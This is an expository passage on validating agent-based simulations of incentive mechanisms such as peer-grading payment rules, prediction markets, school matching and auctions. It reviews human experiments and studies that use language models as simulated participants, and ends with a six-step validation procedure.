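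Any model's results would change if every assumption were replaced, so researchers need a way to decide which assumptions matter. In *How to keep it adequate*, a paper mostly about environmental and land-use models, Troost, Huber and colleagues (2023) define validity as a model's adequacy for its intended purpose. They treat a conclusion drawn from a simulation as an argument with two premises. The first is that if a simulation meets certain conditions and gives a certain result, then a certain conclusion follows. The second is that this simulation meets those conditions and gives that result. In their example, someone might conclude that climate change will increase poverty among farming households because simulated farm incomes fall. The usual condition is that the model predicts real incomes reliably enough, and validation means making the case that this condition holds.

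On this view, validation cannot be a single test after the model is finished. Troost and colleagues offer a twelve-step protocol in which the researcher states the model's purpose and the available data, uses them to justify the choice of model components and fitting methods, and tracks uncertainty through to the conclusion. A component that is adequate for one purpose can be inadequate for another.

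The two-state model of essay grading could be used to rank output agreement and the bonus-and-penalty rule by how well each withstands students who always say 1. It could also be used to predict what share of the published verdicts will be wrong next semester, with three graders per essay.

| Component | Enough for the ranking | Needed for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Graders' accuracy | They call good work good more often than weak work | The actual rates on this course's essays |
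| Share of good essays | Any mix of good and weak | The actual share |
| Share of misreporters | None, since the comparison covers every share | A close estimate |
| Type of misreport | A common constant answer is the main threat | Every type in use, and how common each is |
| Value of points | Students want a high average score | How students will respond to the rule |

The ranking holds for every value in the first three rows, so the researcher doesn't have to know whether graders pass weak work 10% or 30% of the time. Constant reporting never earns more than honesty under the bonus-and-penalty rule, while output agreement always has a tipping share below 100%.

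The failure rate depends on how often honest graders pass weak work, how many students misreport, and how many essays are good. With the original settings, where honest graders pass weak work 20% of the time and 20% of the class always says 1, 16% of verdicts are wrong. That falls to 6% if both rates are 10% and rises to 26% if both are 30%. Nearly all the errors are weak essays that get through, so the original 16% would fall to about 7% if 80% of the essays were good instead of half.

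The ranking still depends on the assumptions in the last two rows. If the misreporters invert their signals, the two rules tie, each with a tipping share of one half. If students care only about a pass mark, a student can gain by always reporting 1 under the bonus-and-penalty rule, even in an honest class. A researcher who claims the ranking has to defend only those two assumptions, and can do so by reasoning about essays and students before collecting any data.

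Past data can help estimate the failure rate if next semester resembles the past. Troost and colleagues call this a representative sample setting, in which the cases of interest belong to the same population as the observations and there are enough observations to control for chance. A model's predictive accuracy on the observations then carries over to the cases of interest. A new payment rule breaks this condition because it is supposed to change how students behave. Past data can still help choose between candidate models, but the prediction then depends on the chosen model being right about how students respond.

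Even choosing between candidates can fail. Suppose last semester's class was the one above, with 20% always saying 1. Reports of "good" then make up 36% of the reports on weak essays and 92% of those on good ones. An honest class of more lenient graders, who pass weak work 36% of the time and good work 92% of the time, would produce the same pattern on every essay and the same 16% of wrong verdicts. Without knowing which reports came from the same student, we cannot tell the two classes apart, however much data we have. Modellers call such candidates equifinal. The two candidates still predict different results if the course adopts the bonus-and-penalty rule. If the rule makes the constant reporters honest, the first class will get 7% of verdicts wrong, while the lenient class will stay at 16%.

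Records that link each report to a student solve this part of the problem, because after ten essays about 20% of the first class would have given only 1s, compared with about 1% of the lenient class. The records don't show whether those students would start reading the essays under the new rule.

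## Checking the simulated agents against real behaviour

A simulated class can match a real one's results and still be wrong about how the students behave, as the constant graders and the lenient graders with identical error rates showed. Researchers therefore need to check both whether people use the listed reporting rules in roughly the assumed proportions and whether the simulation produces the same prices, payments or errors as the real mechanism.

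Both checks need data from people who have used the mechanism, and nobody has used it before deployment. Data from the old rules, such as the real grades in the earlier rerun, are a poor substitute, because people change their behaviour when the rules change. One way to get suitable data is to pay volunteers to use the new rules on a small scale.

### A peer prediction game with real players

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction rule. Players played children visiting a Halloween house, which was equally likely to be type A or type B. Each child privately received one candy. M&M's made up 20% of the candies at a type A house and 70% at a type B house, and the rest were gummy bears. Each child then told a clown which candy they had, and the clown paid them based on how their claims compared. The instructions explained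 that anyone could claim either candy and that the clown couldn't check.

Nearly 2,000 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played the game. Most played in fixed groups of three or four for 20 or 30 rounds. They could see a summary of the others' past claims but couldn't talk to each other. Each earned $1 plus their average reward per round, which ranged from $0.10 to $1.50.

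Payments differed between groups. In the first game, a player matched with one random group member earned 1.50 if both claimed M&M's, 1.20 if both claimed gummy bears, and 0.10 or 0.30 if they disagreed. The second game was plain output agreement, with 1.50 for any match and 0.10 otherwise. The third and fourth games had four players and used rules by Jurca and Faltings that pay most for agreeing with a majority of the others but not all of them. In the fifth, each worker played alone for a flat 0.90 per round.

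| Payments | Honest players | Games that settled on an uninformative equilibrium | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | About 15% throughout | 46% on everyone claiming M&M's | About 5% |
| Both matches pay the same | 32% at the start | 36% on everyone claiming gummy bears | Under 4% |
| Near-agreement pays most, and full agreement is not an equilibrium | 20% throughout | Under 5% on three players against one | None |
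| Near-agreement pays most, and full agreement pays 0.15 | 16% throughout | Under 2% on everyone claiming M&M's | None |
| Flat payment | About 67% throughout | – | – |

Every game used the same candies and drew workers from the same pool. Two-thirds of workers were honest throughout when their payment didn't depend on their claims, compared with a fifth or fewer in the three peer prediction games with comparable figures. Removing or reducing the reward for full agreement stopped groups from settling on it but did not make them honest.

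Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction can do harm where honesty takes about as much effort as strategic behaviour. Honesty took no effort in this game, because the player read the candy off the screen. The result is therefore little evidence of how well these rules serve their usual purpose of getting people to do work they would otherwise skip. The flat-payment players also never saw anybody else's claims, so part of the difference may come from playing alone.

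### Inferring strategies from reports

A single report rarely reveals a player's strategy. A player who gets M&M's and claims M&M's may be honest or may claim M&M's every time. Gao and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model in which an unseen state produces the visible behaviour and can change over time. Here the state is the player's strategy, which consists of the probabilities of claiming M&M's after getting M&M's and after getting gummy bears. Perfect honesty is (1, 0), and always claiming M&M's is (1, 1).

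The model has a fixed number of strategies, a starting share for each, and a table of probabilities for switching from one to another between rounds. The researchers fitted all of these to the data together, without specifying the strategies in advance. They ran the fitting procedure from 100,000 random starting points because it can get stuck on a poor fit. In every game, four strategies scored best on a standard criterion that penalises extra complexity.

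For the first game, the fitted strategies included (0.99, 0.04), which is almost perfect honesty, and (1.00, 0.99), which means almost always claiming M&M's. A player who gets gummy bears and claims M&M's is about 25 times as likely to be using the second strategy as the first. Rounds in which the player gets M&M's give almost no information. Players kept the same strategy from one round to the next at least 90% of the time, so a few rounds with gummy bears are usually enough to identify the strategy. A simpler method, looking for players whose reports fit one strategy from some round until the end, gave almost the same results.

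Two of the fitted strategies matter for anyone who writes strategy lists by hand. More than half the players in the third game claimed M&M's 54% of the time after seeing M&M's and 42% of the time after seeing gummy bears, which is close to tossing a coin. Among the flat-payment players, one fitted strategy was to claim M&M's 16% of the time after seeing M&M's and 96% of the time after seeing gummy bears, which usually meant claiming the opposite candy. Some people evidently use the inverting strategy that Shnayder and colleagues left out, at least when the labels are arbitrary and nothing is at stake.

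The method depends on knowing each player's signal. In the experiment, the researchers knew the signals because they dealt the candies, but a teacher doesn't know what a student privately thought of an essay. A course could estimate this by mixing in some essays that staff have already graded, though a student who honestly disagreed with the staff would then appear to be misreporting.

### Comparing the players with the learning model

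The predictions of the tipping shares and the replicator equation for these games can be calculated from the payments. In the second game, an honest player among honest players earns 0.98 on average, and one who always claims gummy bears earns 0.87. The tipping share is 15% for "always gummy bears" and 25% for "always M&M's", which is higher because M&M's are slightly rarer. The equation therefore favours gummy bears, and so did the players, even though both kinds of match paid the same. Some said in the exit survey that they chose gummy bears because other players were more likely to receive them.

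In a group of three, a single player who always makes the same claim is enough to exceed these tipping shares. Each of the other two faces that player half the time, well above 15% or 25%, so honesty becomes the worse choice for them.

For the first game, the tipping shares are 21% for always claiming M&M's and 19% for always claiming gummy bears, so honesty gives way about equally easily to either. But the players strongly favoured M&M's, the match with the higher payment. About a third claimed M&M's in every round, presumably because they had read the payment table. This starting mix is far past the tipping share, so the equation would lead to the right outcome if it started from there, but it could not have predicted the starting mix.

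The same problem affects the basin sizes in the earlier simulations, which draw starting mixes the same way for every payment rule. Twice as many players began honestly in the second game as in the first (32% against 16%), so the payments had changed behaviour before anyone had learned from experience.

The third game is a clearer failure. Under its payments, the replicator equation has an unstable equilibrium where everyone claims each candy half the time. A small excess of M&M's claims makes claiming M&M's more profitable, and the population shifts until about 98% of claims are the same. Most real players instead stayed close to random claims, and 11% of the games appeared to settle on the unstable equilibrium, so a simulation of this rule would have failed both checks. Twenty rounds may have been too few, or the payment table may have been too complicated for players to see which claim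 was paying better.

### A task that takes effort

The second experiment from 2014 gave more favourable results. In *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) asked Mechanical Turk workers to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The right answer was 34. Some workers first read that such images contain 60 devices on average, which gave them an easy answer to copy. Others saw a hint of 34 or no hint.

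Each bonus scheme had an expected payment of about five cents. Output agreement with some tolerance paid workers for matching another worker's count to within one. A simplified peer truth serum paid six cents for a match, but only one cent if the matching answer was close to the hint. Under the Bayesian truth serum, workers also predict what others will answer. The table shows how far the average answer was from the truth.

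| Bonus | No hint | Hint of 60 | Hint of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 5.63 | 2.94 |
| Vague promise for a "reasonable count" | 2.25 | 6.66 | 9.10 |
| Matching another worker | 0.35 | 3.34 | 2.42 |
| Peer truth serum | – | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.23 | 11.74 | 8.16 |

Under the matching bonus, 60 was the obvious answer for workers to coordinate on. The average error was 3.34, which would result if 13% of workers had answered 60 and the rest had been right on average. So there was at most a modest drift toward 60, whereas 46% of groups in the first candy game ended up fully coordinated. Faltings and colleagues measured accuracy rather than coordination, so this is only an indirect test.

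The advantage of the peer truth serum is less certain than it appears in the table. Its error was significantly lower than with no bonus, but the difference from the matching bonus fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). When the researchers ran the task with no bonus and paid one cent instead of five, the error with a hint of 60 fell to 2.84. Against that figure, the peer truth serum cut the error by about 72% instead of 86%. The researchers also ran the schemes in successive batches instead of assigning workers at random, so differences between the batches of workers could also have affected the results.

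The failure of the Bayesian truth serum is a warning for researchers who use simulations. In theory, it rewards honesty even if the designer doesn't know workers' beliefs, but only 78% of workers found its instructions clear, compared with 95% under the other schemes. Simulated agents follow the strategy the researcher gives them and never misread the instructions.

Several differences could explain why one experiment found coordination and the other didn't. Shnayder and colleagues suggested the number of possible reports, since players of the candy game had only two constant claims to settle on, while the counting workers could enter any number. Faltings and colleagues point out that, unlike ordinary online tasks, the candy game took little effort and was repeated many times. The counting workers also did the task once and never learned what others had answered. Nobody varied these features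 separately, so the number of possible reports is a plausible but untested explanation.

Peer grading has some features of each experiment. Students choose among many possible grades and must work to form an opinion, as in the counting task, but they repeat the task for a semester and can compare results. The repetition is a good reason to worry, because in the first candy game the share of groups coordinating on M&M's rose from 8% at the start to 46% at the end.

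### Traders sorted into strategies

Few simulations of mechanisms have gone through both checks. One that has is in *Comparing Prediction Market Mechanisms* (Klingert and Meyer, 2018), which compares two sets of rules for prediction markets. In these markets, people trade contracts whose value depends on an uncertain event, and the price serves as a forecast. In a continuous double auction, traders post offers to buy and sell, and a trade happens when someone accepts one. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, an automated market maker is always ready to trade, at prices that a formula adjusts after each trade.

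Klingert and Meyer used data from a laboratory experiment by Hanson and colleagues, in which 48 traders took part in double auctions with twelve traders each. Each contract paid 0, 40 or 100. Half the traders in a market could rule out one of the two wrong values, and the other half could rule out the other. Because the experimenters had assigned this information, Klingert and Meyer knew the expected payoff of each contract given what each trader knew.

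The researchers checked every offer and trade against simple rules, such as "buy below your expected value and sell above it". A trader who acts at random follows such a rule about half the time, so they assigned a trader to a rule only if the trader followed it significantly more often than that. Of the 48 traders, 31 or 32 fitted the expected-value rule best, 2 or 3 followed past prices, and 14 were indistinguishable from random. When the researchers added rules that mix expected value with recent prices, they could no longer tell well which rule each trader followed. Between 13 and 21 traders fitted the pure expected-value rule, and between 12 and 22 fitted the average of expected value and the last price.

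The outcome check compared the average squared distance between the final price and the true value, where lower is better.

| Twelve traders | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Real traders | 1,185 |
| All using expected value | 1,079 |
| All averaging expected value and last price | 1,030 |
| Eight and four of the above types | 1,084 |
| Four of each type, plus four random traders | 1,772 |
| All using a learning rule | 1,420 |
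| All random | 2,558 |

Markets with no random traders came closest to the real average accuracy, so comparing averages alone would have favoured leaving random traders out. But the market with four random traders better reproduced how much accuracy varied from one market to the next. It also fits better with the first check, in which randomness couldn't be ruled out for more than a quarter of the real traders.

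That choice affects the comparison of the two rules. Over all 1,215 combinations of settings, their accuracy was nearly tied, with the double auction better in 630 and the market maker in 585. With four random traders in twelve, the market maker was more accurate in 211 of 243 combinations, because its formula limits how far one foolish trade can move the price. When the true value was at either end of the range, the double auction was more accurate about 70% of the time, because traders under the market maker often ran out of money before they could push the price far enough. The market maker also led to about twice as many trades and much steadier prices.

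The original experiment used only the double auction, so neither check covers the market maker. Klingert and Meyer gave their agents the same strategies under both rules and list this as a limitation. Real traders might learn to trade differently under a market maker, for instance by saving money to trade heavily at the end. The study can therefore show only how the rules affect traders with fixed strategies, which is enough to choose hypotheses for the next laboratory experiment.

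### When people misreport although honesty is best

Laboratory evidence suggests that people often misreport their preferences even under rules that make honesty the best choice whatever others do. Under deferred acceptance, a rule for assigning students to schools, students apply to schools in order of preference. Each school provisionally keeps the best applicants it has seen and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. A student can't gain by submitting a false list. In the human experiment that *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* uses as its benchmark, only about 55% of participants submitted their true preferences. About 70% did so under EADA, which lacks that guarantee. In experiments where participants choose in random order from what is left, which also makes honesty optimal, 40% to 60% were truthful.

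Auctions show the same pattern. In a second-price auction, the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. When Kagel and Levin ran such auctions in 1993, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value and only 27% equalled it. People do much better if the price rises and they choose when to drop out. Their bids then miss the best bid by an average of about 3.5% of the expected bid, compared with 9.3% for sealed bids in the same setting. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reconstructed these two figures from published summaries of several experiments.

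A simulation therefore needs evidence for truthful behaviour even under a dominant-strategy rule. A population for Kong's determinant rule, for example, should include some students who misreport even though they gain nothing or lose by it. Their reports still damage the grades. The way a rule is presented can also change how people behave, but a sealed bid and a rising price are identical in a model that contains only the payments.

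### Language models as stand-ins

Since about 2023, many researchers have used language models as simulated participants. A language model can read the same instructions as a human volunteer, so the researcher no longer has to write the agents' strategies. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed this work and found that many studies checked only whether the agents seemed believable. Even the most rigorous studies did not establish that the output was accurate enough for the simulation's purpose.

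Methods for validating simulated agents differ in two ways. They can be internal to the model or use outside evidence, and they can rely on judgment or on measurement. Asking people whether the agents seem human uses outside evidence but relies on judgment. Varying the simulation's settings gives measurable results but is internal to the model. A mechanism designer needs a check that is both external and measurable, such as comparing the agents' strategies and outcomes with human data.

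Larooij and Törnberg also argue that language models make validation harder, because nobody can trace why a model gave a particular answer and the same prompt can produce different answers. The training text can contain the very events the simulation is supposed to generate, so the agents may repeat a known result. This is a serious concern for classic experiments, whose results appear in many textbooks and papers. If an agent overbids like Kagel and Levin's participants, it may have learned to do so from descriptions of their experiment, and it might not behave like a human under a new rule.

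In one of the more careful comparisons, Shah and colleagues had five language models bid against copies of themselves in seven auction formats. For each format, they calculated how far bids were from the theoretical best and compared the results on three points with those of human experiments.

- **Size of the errors.** No model's errors were within the plausible human range in more than two of the five formats for which the researchers had calculated such a range.
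- **Direction.** Humans mostly bid too much in second-price auctions. GPT-4o mostly bid too little, as did two others. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to err in the human direction.
- **Ranking of the formats by difficulty.** GPT-4o put 8 of the 10 pairs of formats in the same order as humans did. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash each agreed on 5 of 6 pairs, in the four formats for which they had enough data.

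Shah and colleagues recommend using such models to screen which of two designs people will find harder, but not to predict how far or in which direction people will err. The evidence that the models rank designs as people do is encouraging but limited. A random ordering of five formats would agree with the human ordering on at least 8 of the 10 pairs about 12% of the time. All three models agree that first-price auctions are harder than second-price ones, but they probably learned from much of the same text, so they are not three independent confirmations.

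GPT-5-mini, the only model in the comparison that reasons at length before answering, was less like human bidders because it reasoned better. It bid almost perfectly in the sealed-bid auctions where each bidder knew their own value, and made too few errors for the formats to be ranked by difficulty. Llama-3-8B, a small model, made large errors, which ranked the formats in the opposite order from human errors. The three models that most resembled people date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models that reason at length will probably behave more like GPT-5-mini unless someone trains or instructs them to behave like people.

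The school-matching study shows how a gap between simulated and human behaviour could distort a comparison of mechanisms. Its agents, which ran on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported honestly 95% of the time under deferred acceptance and 87% under EADA. Humans given the same instructions reported honestly about 55% and 70% of the time, respectively. A designer who relied on the agents would have overestimated honesty under both rules and wrongly concluded that people report more honestly under deferred acceptance.

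Language-model agents may vary too little even if their average behaviour is right. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites reviews that found agents drifting toward an "average persona", and notes that most studies of the question report less variation than in human populations. This error matters a lot because tipping shares depend on minorities. Under output agreement, a real class in which 35% of graders always say 1 would drift away from honesty, but a simulated class in which everyone behaves like the typical student would start entirely honest and stay that way.

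Another option is to train the model on human choices. Shah and colleagues point to Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on a large collection of choices from human experiments. Researchers usually test such a model by having it predict the choices of people whose data it never saw. This shows whether it has learned how people in general behave instead of memorising individuals, but the new people have usually taken part in the same kind of experiment. A mechanism designer needs the model to predict behaviour under a rule that was missing from the training data, which is harder.

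The two tests could give very different results in the candy games. A model trained on half the groups in the first two games could probably predict the other half well, since more than a third of the groups in each game settled on a common claim. If it predicted the same behaviour in the third game, it would be badly wrong, because fewer than 5% of the groups there settled on any fixed pattern of claims.

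### A procedure

Suppose a course that has never rewarded careful grading wants to adopt the bonus-and-penalty rule. The teacher could test the simulation in six steps.

1. **Collect reports with known signals, or something close to them.** Staff can grade a sample of essays and add them to every student's pile. The records should link each report to a student.

2. **Infer the strategies.** The researcher fits a model like the one for the candy game and compares the result with the hand-written list. Any common pattern that is missing from the list, such as near-random grading, goes into the simulation. So does the share of students using each strategy in the first week. If the strategies will have to respond to new payments, the model should make the chance of switching depend on what each strategy earns. Gao and colleagues' version doesn't, so it can describe the players in one game but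 can't predict what they would do in another.

3. **Hold out whole groups and whole rules.** Students in the same class influence one another, so splitting a class between fitting and testing would make the predictions look better than they are. If data exist for several payment rules, the researcher should also leave out one rule entirely and try to predict behaviour under it.

4. **Write down predictions before the trial.** These should cover both strategies and outcomes, for instance the share of students who give constant grades by week ten and the share of wrong verdicts. A simple forecast, such as "the same behaviour as last year", shows whether the simulation adds anything. It also helps to include a rival model that predicts something different.

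5. **Run a small trial under real conditions.** Students should have real credit at stake and see the final wording of the rule, and chance should decide which classes use it. The trial should last long enough for habits to form. After one round of the first candy game, a researcher would have seen 8% of groups coordinating and might have stopped there.

6. **Compare, revise and test again.** If the strategies match but the outcome doesn't, the fault is probably in how the simulator applies the rule or forms opinions. If the outcome matches but the strategies don't, the agreement may be luck, and it may vanish when the rule changes.

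The size of the trial depends on what the teacher wants to learn. A hundred students are enough to tell a 5% rate of constant grading from a 20% rate. But if the teacher is worried that a whole class might drift to a common answer, each class counts as one observation. If three trial classes all stay honest, the true rate of drifting classes could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Ten honest classes lower that limit to 26%, and thirty lower it to about 10%. A single course will rarely have that many classes, so the teacher would have to pool results with other courses or keep watching for constant grades after adopting the rule.

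Once the researcher has used the trial to revise the simulation, the same data can no longer test it. The revised version needs a new prediction for classes that haven't started yet.
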